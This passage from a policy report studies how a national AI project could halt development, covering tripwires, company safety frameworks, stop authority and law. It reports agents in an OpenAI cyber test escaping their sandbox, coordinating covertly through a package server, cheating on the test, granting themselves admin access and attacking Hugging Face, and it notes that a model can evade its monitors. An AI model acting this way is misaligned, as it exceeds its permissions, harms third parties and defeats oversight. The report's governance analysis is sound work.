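3. Before internal deployment, when the project could approve some uses and refuse others.
4. Before each expansion of permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

The project's board would judge the safety case at each one and would need a supermajority to let work continue. The board would also decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. It might tolerate less risk of losing control, which can't be reversed, than of power becoming too concentrated.

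Tripwires would still operate between checkpoints, with Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting line below each halting line. The gap between the lines should depend on how fast results change. Suppose the halting line is a 60% score on a dangerous task, and scores have never risen by more than 20 points between tests. With a reporting line at 40%, a model that scored just under 40% on one test should still be below 60% on the next, so the leaders get at least one warning before the halting line. If a new training method raises scores by 30 points between tests, they may get none.

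Nobody knows how to predict such jumps well. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its tests and its danger thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped the figure in 2024 because the science could not support a precise number. A project that cannot predict jumps well either could set its reporting line very low, though this would produce many uninteresting reports.

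Another limit, Hastings-Woodhouse points out, is that many existing tests measure abilities far below the level that would cause a catastrophe. She wants "limit evals", which test whether a model can do the whole of something disastrous, such as guiding an amateur through an entire weapons project. They would be expensive, and a good set might take years to develop. If the project finds that it can't develop them in time, she thinks it should pause work on making models more capable.

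A tripwire can put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability. OpenAI tightened its rules for the model on that basis, more than three weeks before announcing that Astra had reached that level. A threshold written as "the testers can't rule out X" is crossed much earlier than "the testers have found X". Poor tests also trigger the first kind of threshold sooner instead of later.

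### If nobody can make the safety case

One objection to checkpoints, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, is that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument a developer can make in such a case: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would prevent harm even if it has them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

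The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working once the model is capable enough. The second depends on monitors that the model can't evade, and OpenAI has found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. That leaves an argument about the model's intentions, which is hard to support if the model can recognise a test.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project should strictly require a safety case because so much is at stake, but she thinks a watertight one may be impossible by the time the project can train very advanced models. If she is right on both points, pauses are likely, as she concludes. A government that approves her design should therefore expect to use the halt and budget for it.

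A critic could object that this turns the checkpoint into an indefinite ban. Leaders who have spent billions on a project might then start accepting weak safety cases, and the formal approval would make a risky step look safe. This is a serious problem, and narrower approvals would only partly solve it. A safety case has to cover a stated use, so a project could approve a model for a month of monitoring research inside an isolated network, without letting it help train a successor. The teams would then have far less to prove than they would for a broader approval.

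Narrowing doesn't help much at the first checkpoint, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The case there has to rest on smaller models, the security of the site, and the project's record of predicting its own results. A project whose last three forecasts of a model's abilities were badly wrong should fail this checkpoint even if every existing model behaves well.

### Alarms that are mostly false

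Any threshold for halting is a tradeoff between halting unnecessarily and missing a real event. Suppose that a project has a 1% chance of a serious breach in any month, and that its indicator catches 80% of breaches but gives a false alarm in 2% of months without one. Over 10,000 months, the indicator would on average catch 80 of 100 breaches and give 198 false alarms, so about 71% of its alarms would be false.

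1. Breaches happen in 100 months, and the indicator catches 80 of them.
2. The other 9,900 months are quiet, and the indicator gives a false alarm in 198 of them.
3. The project therefore gets 278 alarms, of which 80 are real, or 29%.

False alarms occur about once every 50 months. Leaders should know this before the first one. Otherwise, one needless halt may convince them that the indicator is broken.

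The project could add a second, equally accurate indicator whose errors are independent of the first's. The project would then have to choose whether to halt when either indicator goes off or only when both do.

| Rule | Breaches caught | Chance that an alarm is real | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on the only indicator | 80% | 29% | About 4 years |
| Halt if both go off | 64% | 94% | About 210 years |
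| Halt if either goes off | 96% | 20% | About 2 years |

Requiring both indicators to go off makes an alarm very credible, but the project then misses more than a third of breaches. It can get some of the benefits of both rules by halting briefly on the first alarm while it checks the other indicator. The chance of a real breach rises to 94% if the second indicator also goes off, in which case the halt continues, and falls to about 8% if it doesn't.

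These figures depend heavily on the indicators being independent. If both rely on the same computer logs, an intruder who edits the logs can evade both, and one faulty log can trigger both falsely. In the worst case, the second indicator adds nothing and the chance stays at 29%. A better pair would be a check of network traffic and a physical inspection of the machines, which are less likely to fail together.

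The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common breaches are assumed to be. If they happen in 5% of months instead of 1%, an alarm from the single indicator is right 68% of the time. A project that shared Harris and Harris's belief that spies are already inside the leading companies should take a single alarm much more seriously than one that considered breaches rare.

### When a halt is worth its cost

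Whether a 29% chance justifies a halt depends on the cost of halting, *C*, and the loss a halt would avert, *L*. Let *p* be the chance that the breach is real and *D* the damage it would do. *L* is the part of *D* that a halt would prevent, which is rarely all of it.

If the project continues, its average loss is *p* × *D*. If it halts, it pays *C* whether or not the breach is real, and on average it still suffers *p* × (*D* − *L*), the damage that the halt can't prevent. Halting is the cheaper choice when

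*C* + *p* × (*D* − *L*) < *p* × *D*, which simplifies to *p* × *L* > *C*.

The project should halt if the probability of a breach, multiplied by the loss a halt would avert, exceeds the cost of halting. Suppose a two-week halt costs $200 million and would avert a $1 billion loss if there is a breach. If the probability of a breach after one alarm is 29%, the expected benefit of halting is about $290 million, so one alarm is enough. If the halt would avert only $500 million, the expected benefit is about $145 million, and the project should wait for the second indicator before paying for the full two weeks.

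The formula also implies that a tripwire can change the right decision only if the loss averted by a halt is between about 3.5 and 490 times the loss it causes. Below that range, an alarm doesn't justify a halt. Above it, the project should be halted even in a month without an alarm, because there is still about a 0.2% chance that the indicator has missed a breach.

Losing control of a superintelligence could easily be thousands of times worse than a delay. A tripwire of ordinary quality can't justify continuing in the face of that danger, so the project has to show that the risk is very small before it starts. This is the best argument for using checkpoints for control and tripwires for most security breaches. The argument is weaker if a delay would also be very harmful, and that harm includes whatever a rival gains in the meantime.

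No project will have accurate estimates of the probability of disaster or the harm from halting, so a leader who wants to continue can justify doing so by adjusting both slightly. The project should calculate the halt threshold in advance and write down only that threshold.

### What the companies have promised

Private developers have been writing halt conditions since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published safety policies and that eight of those policies included conditions for halting development.

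OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main danger levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

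A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first applied the level to Astra. It partly delayed the model's development, then continued under tighter safeguards.

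According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level. But a review of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds. A company in that position knows when to stop but has not decided what would let it start again, so it will have to decide that while the halt is costing it money. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

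Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR counts the company among the eight with halting conditions. However, several of the framework's thresholds became harder to test between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold for automated AI research mentioned progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without them, and it now allows itself to consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors.

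Anthropic has changed its promise the most. Its original September 2023 policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

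Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its strictest standards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't oblige it to do so.

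The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay as needed, though the commitment to delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their protections.

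Both commitments depend on what "highly capable" means. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 clarified that a model doesn't meet the second test if it only keeps progress from slowing, however much progress would have slowed without it. Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold hard to apply. A project that used a similar threshold for automated research could argue for months about whether it had reached that threshold.

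Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gives the company some credit for honesty but thinks it has replaced hard barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. One participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, rejected the idea that the old promise had always depended on other companies, recalling that Anthropic's employees had never described it that way.

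In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a much simpler rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on future models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The rule has no indicator, so there is no test result to dispute, and an auditor could check compliance from the usage records. Its weakness is that the restart depends only on the date, so a model that worried the testers on day 13 could be used for research on its successor two days later unless another rule prevented it.

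### How the promises score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting rules that already exist elsewhere in the industry.

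The study found that most companies have no clear and binding commitment to halt if their safety measures prove insufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the best score on that criterion, 50%. Meta promises to stop if it can't reduce a critical risk, but its threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not meet the threshold if a rival's model is equally dangerous. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. xAI's wording is not a usable halt condition if careful readers can't agree on whether it is a promise to halt.

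The scores measure documents rather than behaviour, so a company with a detailed policy would do well even if it ignored that policy, and a cautious company would do badly if its policy were short. The standard is deliberately higher than anything the industry has reached. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's 50% score for halting is out of date, because the study assessed version 2.2 of its policy, before the company removed the unilateral pause.

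### Fixed rules and discretion

Companies have some good reasons for avoiding fixed rules. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to run evaluations often instead of improving them. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger required. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it once overran its timetable by three days because the testers wanted better results. If sensible decisions like that count as violations, people will learn to ignore the rule.

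Discretion can also lead to more caution. Reuters reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, although no incident had occurred. None of the delay commitments in its policy clearly required the postponement.

Leaders have the most freedom to interpret a rule when they most want to continue. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which were missing from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The company may have decided for good reasons that the draft was badly calibrated, but it published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

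The law may even encourage vague wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates the framework it published. A company takes little legal risk if it promises only to "consider" halting, but it could be fined if it promises to halt at a particular test score and then doesn't.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a national project could use a single set of thresholds without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Its leaders would still face pressure from rivals abroad and from a government that had paid for results, so the rules for changing a threshold matter as much as the threshold itself.

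One solution is to let leaders halt the project whenever they are worried, without waiting for an indicator, but require them to halt once a threshold has been crossed. Only an authority outside the project could grant an exception, and it would have to give its reasons in writing. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately, but looser ones would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so nobody could loosen a threshold to exempt a model that had just crossed it.

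Suppose a model scores 65% on a test with a halting line of 60%, and the testers discover that a flaw in the test inflated the result. Under this arrangement, the halt would stay in force while they repaired the test and ran it again, which might delay the project by a week. To shorten such delays, the project could keep a second, independently written version of each important test ready to use.

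## Who can order a halt, and what does it stop?

A halt condition needs somebody with the power to act on it, and the person who first sees the danger may have very little power. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants every member of the technical staff, however junior, to be able to stop a training run. Under her design, an engineer on a night shift who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could halt the run.

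1. The engineer asks a designated contact, a senior colleague on duty, to stop the run.
2. The contact stops it. Nobody else has to agree.
3. Within the hour, the engineer sends a report justifying the stop to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
4. If the threat seems credible, the report goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
5. The board decides whether to extend the halt or let the run resume.

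Pausing a single run is technically simple, but getting the permissions takes time, so she allows only one intermediary. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer has no such protection. A persuasive model could convince the engineer that nothing is wrong, and the intermediary would never hear about the problem, so automated monitors should also be able to trigger the stop.

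The design is unclear about what happens if nobody answers the engineer's report. Hastings-Woodhouse wants longer pauses to require approval from more senior people, which suggests that the run restarts if no one approves an extension. But she also wants a safety case and a supermajority of the board before training resumes. A project could reconcile the two by letting the contact restart a run in the first hour if the risk-monitoring team has looked at the evidence and found no credible threat. Otherwise the run would stay stopped until the board voted, even if the delay happened only because a manager was asleep.

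The President could also order an immediate halt, for example during a crisis with a rival country alarmed by the project's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. The President's order would therefore go through the same contact, and a contact who was ill, bribed or threatened could block both the engineer and the President. The project should have two contacts on duty at each site, either of whom can stop the run.

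### Does stop authority invite sabotage?

Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a spy, or an employee who opposes the project, could keep stopping it while claiming safety concerns. She considers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk-monitoring team must review the request quickly. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly a model could get out of control. Some researchers think a self-improving AI could become vastly more capable within hours or minutes. She calls this speculative but hard to rule out in advance, so she thinks the most cautious policy is to let everyone stop a run immediately. Requiring senior approval after an hour should limit the damage a saboteur can do.

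Her reply seems right for short stops. If each of 500 engineers mistakenly stopped a run for an hour once every five years, the project would lose about 100 hours a year, or roughly 1% of its time. A saboteur who stopped a run for an hour every day would take up about 4% of the project's time, and would have to sign a report each time. A spy with the same access could do far more harm by quietly corrupting the training data.

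Forged evidence is a bigger danger. A saboteur who planted a convincing sign of tampering could persuade the board to halt for weeks, and the one-hour limit would not prevent this. Before the board extends a halt, investigators should check the original records themselves instead of relying on a report from whoever requested the halt.

### The board

The board in this design consists of technical experts under civilian leadership. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose them mainly on the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints that board's members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the statute requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety.

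The department has to respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board binding power, as it did for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the project's checkpoints, the board would decide only whether a step was technically safe, leaving diplomacy and strategy to others. She admits that the technical question is hard to separate from the others, since fear of a rival could make members accept more risk without noticing.

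A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test. Resuming training after a pause would take a supermajority, such as four votes on a board of five. The three-member limit would then prevent the President's party from restarting the project by itself. The statute should require four votes even when some seats are empty. Otherwise, a President could get a supermajority by leaving the opponents' seats unfilled. The drawback is that two members could block a restart indefinitely.

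Deciding who counts as an expert would also be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would recruit people who know those concepts well, from independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research and from the bodies that test military technology. But the same survey found that familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted how people saw the risk, so a critic could fairly say that her selection rule would produce a board inclined to keep the project stopped. Including experts in military testing would only partly answer that objection.

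### Signatures, keys and the nuclear example

Harris and Harris instead give the power to the project's leaders for strategy, security and control, whose joint sign-off is required before a risky training run can start. Any one of them could block a run by refusing to sign, but the proposal doesn't specify who could stop a run already in progress. If a halt also needed every signature, the strategy leader could keep a run going over the objections of the other two. A project that adopts joint sign-off should require all the signatures to start or restart work, but only one to stop it.

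The proposed ombudsman for AI control would report directly to the project's leadership. One of the ombudsman's jobs would be to assess the risk when leaders wanted to loosen containment, for instance so that an AI could support offensive cyber operations. The ombudsman would also have "some amount of authority" over the whole project, which could mean the power to halt it or only a right to be consulted. A right to be consulted adds little in an emergency, so the project's founding rules should give the ombudsman the power to halt.

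Harris and Harris also asked nuclear specialists what a superintelligence project could learn from the control of nuclear weapons. In some contexts, base commanders have delegated authority to launch without an order from the President, with extra checks, so that they can respond quickly. Harris and Harris suggest that the project work out which decisions a few people can make on the spot and which must go to somebody more accountable to voters. The people on the spot should be able to halt work, but those higher up should decide whether to restart it. Delegating a halt is much safer than delegating a launch, because nobody can undo a launch.

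Nuclear forces also use codes and keys to show that an order is genuine. Restarting should require stronger proof of identity than halting, because a forged order to halt would waste time, while a forged order to restart could be disastrous. The Israeli law professor Perez (2026) adds in *The Law of Stop* that the AI should be unable to judge whether a stop order binds it or to disable whatever enforces the order. Codes are less useful for controlling how people use a model because, as Harris and Harris point out, the operator of a nuclear weapon has very few choices, while the user of an AI system can give it almost any instruction.

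### When the person who can halt is the problem

A director who has ordered staff to switch off a monitor is unlikely to halt the project because the monitor is off. Harris and Harris ask, but do not answer, how a project could remove a leader who seems to be compromised and how it could protect the removal process from being compromised too.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board is a good defence against a rogue director, who could not overrule a body whose power came from Congress, but a weaker one against a rogue President. In her design the President can order a halt but the board decides on the restart, which limits what a President could do alone. However, the President would also appoint the board's members, and a President who could dismiss them at will could replace anyone who voted against the President's wishes. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the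 project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would fail if the President, as commander-in-chief, were leading the coup.

A leader can also abuse the power to halt. A director might stop everyone else's use of the AI in the name of safety while keeping private access. A President might use a legal power over private developers to punish a company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks this possibility could be a good reason, even for someone who takes safety seriously, to limit an emergency shutdown power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects more broadly in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator is the single point of failure in such plans.

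The project could reduce the danger with two rules. Anyone suspected of causing an oversight failure could still order a halt but would have no say in ending one. Any halt triggered by an oversight failure would also suspend the leaders' own access to the models.

Somebody still has to enforce those rules against a leader who ignores them. Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. If the board controlled the renewals, a director who defied its vote could not use the chips after the current authorisation ran out. The board would need reliable evidence for each renewal, or it would end up approving them automatically. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a RAND estimate that such mechanisms could take several years to develop and deploy. Until then, the board could employ the people who control the power and network connections at each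 data centre.

### What the halt covers

Stopping everything would be simple, but it would also stop the work needed to fix the problem.

New training runs are the easiest work to stop, because the project loses only time. They should stop under all three triggers, although a breach at one site need not stop training at another site that inspectors have cleared. Stopping a run in progress leaves expensive chips idle, but the project can save the partly trained model and resume later. Letting the run finish is risky if the trigger concerns control, because a model can become dangerous before its training ends.

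Internal deployment is harder to stop because the agents are already acting on other systems. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None is enough alone. If operators stop the model from producing output, other systems may still carry out the instructions it has already sent. If they cut off one tool, the agent's program may try another. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a shared software repository as a message board, which adds a seventh place to intervene.

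When a private developer runs a system, several companies may control the points where it can be stopped. A national project that ran its own data centres could control them all and rehearse using them in a fixed order. Operators might first cut off the agents' access to tools and to one another, then cancel pending instructions, save the logs and stop the programs. They would cut the power only if that failed. If the sudden loss of a system would be dangerous, as with one defending a power grid, the project should keep it running until people or simpler software could take over. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

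The project should freeze stored weights, so that nobody may use, copy, move or delete them without permission. Deleting them would protect against future theft, but it would also destroy evidence of tampering, which a leader with something to hide might want destroyed.

Safety research is the best candidate for an exemption, since it may produce the fix that lets the project restart. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day bar on using new frontier models for research on future ones. But teams could relabel other work as safety research. An experiment that teaches a model to find flaws in code, for example, could count as research on defence or as an improvement in the model's hacking ability. The board should therefore approve named experiments and the models they may use, rather than exempt a whole department.

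| Work | Serious security breach | Control looks too difficult | Oversight is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Stop at affected sites | Stop for any larger model | Stop |
| Runs in progress | Stop at affected sites and save a copy | Stop if the model would be larger than the last one that passed | Stop and save a copy |
| Internal deployment | Stop affected models | Allow only uses that monitors can reliably check | Stop agents that can reach weights or training code, and leaders' private use |
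| Stored weights | Freeze | Keep, with access for approved tests | Freeze, with a key held outside the project |
| Safety research | Continue on models known to be clean | Continue | Continue where an outside overseer can watch |

The oversight column is the strictest because, when oversight fails, the project can no longer trust its own reports about security and control.

### How work restarts

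Perez found no AI law that specifies who may let a stopped system return to service, or on what evidence. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case showing that they had found and fixed the cause of the halt, and that someone who didn't build the fix had tested it. The case would also have to include a plan for emergencies that arise after the model is back in internal use.

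The board could then restart the work in stages. It might first let safety researchers use the model on an isolated network, then approve limited internal use, then resume the interrupted training run, and finally allow larger models. Each stage would give the board evidence for deciding whether to approve the next. After an oversight failure, an inspector general or a committee of Congress should first confirm that the board is independent and properly informed, because a compromised board can't certify that it has been fixed.

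Perez proposes that emergency orders to private companies expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. This would protect a company from an official who halted its work out of spite and then did nothing. A national project's own halts need to stay in force until they are shown to be unnecessary, or its leaders could wait for them to expire.

### What the law allows

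These arrangements would mostly need new laws. Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides the legal questions of who may stop a system, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies Perez examined, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop would have been possible but the means or the authority was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those. The pattern reversed for systems that act with little supervision, where the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. That suggests a project needs working controls before it decides who may use them. But only six of the 30 cases involved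 software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Two language models first classified the incidents, and a decision to treat deepfakes as a legal problem raised the overall share of cases attributed to missing authority.

The European Union has the strongest power now in force over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers only models on the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a secret project that never offered its model there.

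US states mostly require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law lets the officials who receive a report stop the model, and no federal AI law gives officials that power either. The federal government used export controls when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

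Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Perez reports that it would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a defined incident, and that the order would stay in force while the company sought reconsideration.

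A draft bill that Anthropic circulated, and that leaked in October 2026, would give the government less power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

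The judge would be a check on a vindictive President. But if the Commerce Department itself had failed as overseer, nobody else in the government could ask for a halt. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

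Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require an imminent risk before a halt, so they would apply much later than the Gladstone triggers. The theft of a model's weights, or evidence that a future model will be too hard to control, might not count as an imminent risk.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed acting earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals would require a risk assessment before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe. If the government could act on the pre-training assessment, it could block a risky training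 run before it began. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it halt development? |
|---|---|---|
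| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | No, but it can take a model off the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it requires reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it requires reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | It could shut down a running system after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft, under revision | It could block release or use, through a court |
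| Amodei's proposals | Outline for legislation | Yes, including before training starts |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Announced in September | Yes, through a permanent ban on superintelligence |

All the American proposals mainly target companies. If the government ran the project itself, officials under the President would decide whether to stop the President's own programme. A board that could overrule them would need its own statute, which the President could veto.

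In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives from January, so they would need many Republican votes. Wiblin sees some signs of supermajorities for kill switches, and thinks Congress could require companies to fix the security weaknesses that let China steal weights before the companies train more powerful models. That would put a security halt condition into law for private developers. Binding a President who wanted to keep a national project running would be much harder, so Congress should create the board before it funds the project.

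## What happened when AI work was actually halted?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its own model development, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. These are the closest precedents for halting a national project. Both times, the people in charge had to decide how much evidence justified stopping, what to stop and when work could restart, and they made most of these decisions after the trouble had begun.

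### OpenAI's missed chances to stop

OpenAI's case centres on ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a program hosted by OpenAI that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible.

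The trouble started in May, during earlier training runs, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time, but in early July the leaders who handled security incidents still didn't understand how significant the problems were.

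On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access, so on 5 July they took the program offline. They fixed the flaw they had found, rebuilt Artifactory and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

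This was a small halt with a poor condition for resuming work. The engineers had repaired the known fault, but nobody had to show that the agents would stay inside the sandbox or had stopped looking for ways out.

Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents inferred that it might hold material about their tasks. They found login credentials that its users had exposed online, and used these and flaws in the company's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

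One agent paused, writing that the attack was probably unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Some agents declined to take part. Many of the attacking agents already had the hidden answer, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

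Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were breaking into the company's internal systems. The next day, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably looking at the same incident.

### What OpenAI stopped

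On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes off from outside networks. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, had driven most of the attack. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work involving that model's family and locking the weights. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The halt order therefore took at least six days longer to carry out than the people in charge believed. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. A national project would need such tools, and an up-to-date register of every copy of every model, before its first emergency.

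The company then slowed development of its newest models, including Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements.

| What stopped | How long | What OpenAI required before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by run | A more restricted way to execute code, then a review of each run |
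| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | A move to systems that met the standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and new safety and security requirements |

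OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the approved systems first so that it could restart early. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests by experts, the model had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer behind it. Some smaller experiments were still on hold then. OpenAI released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

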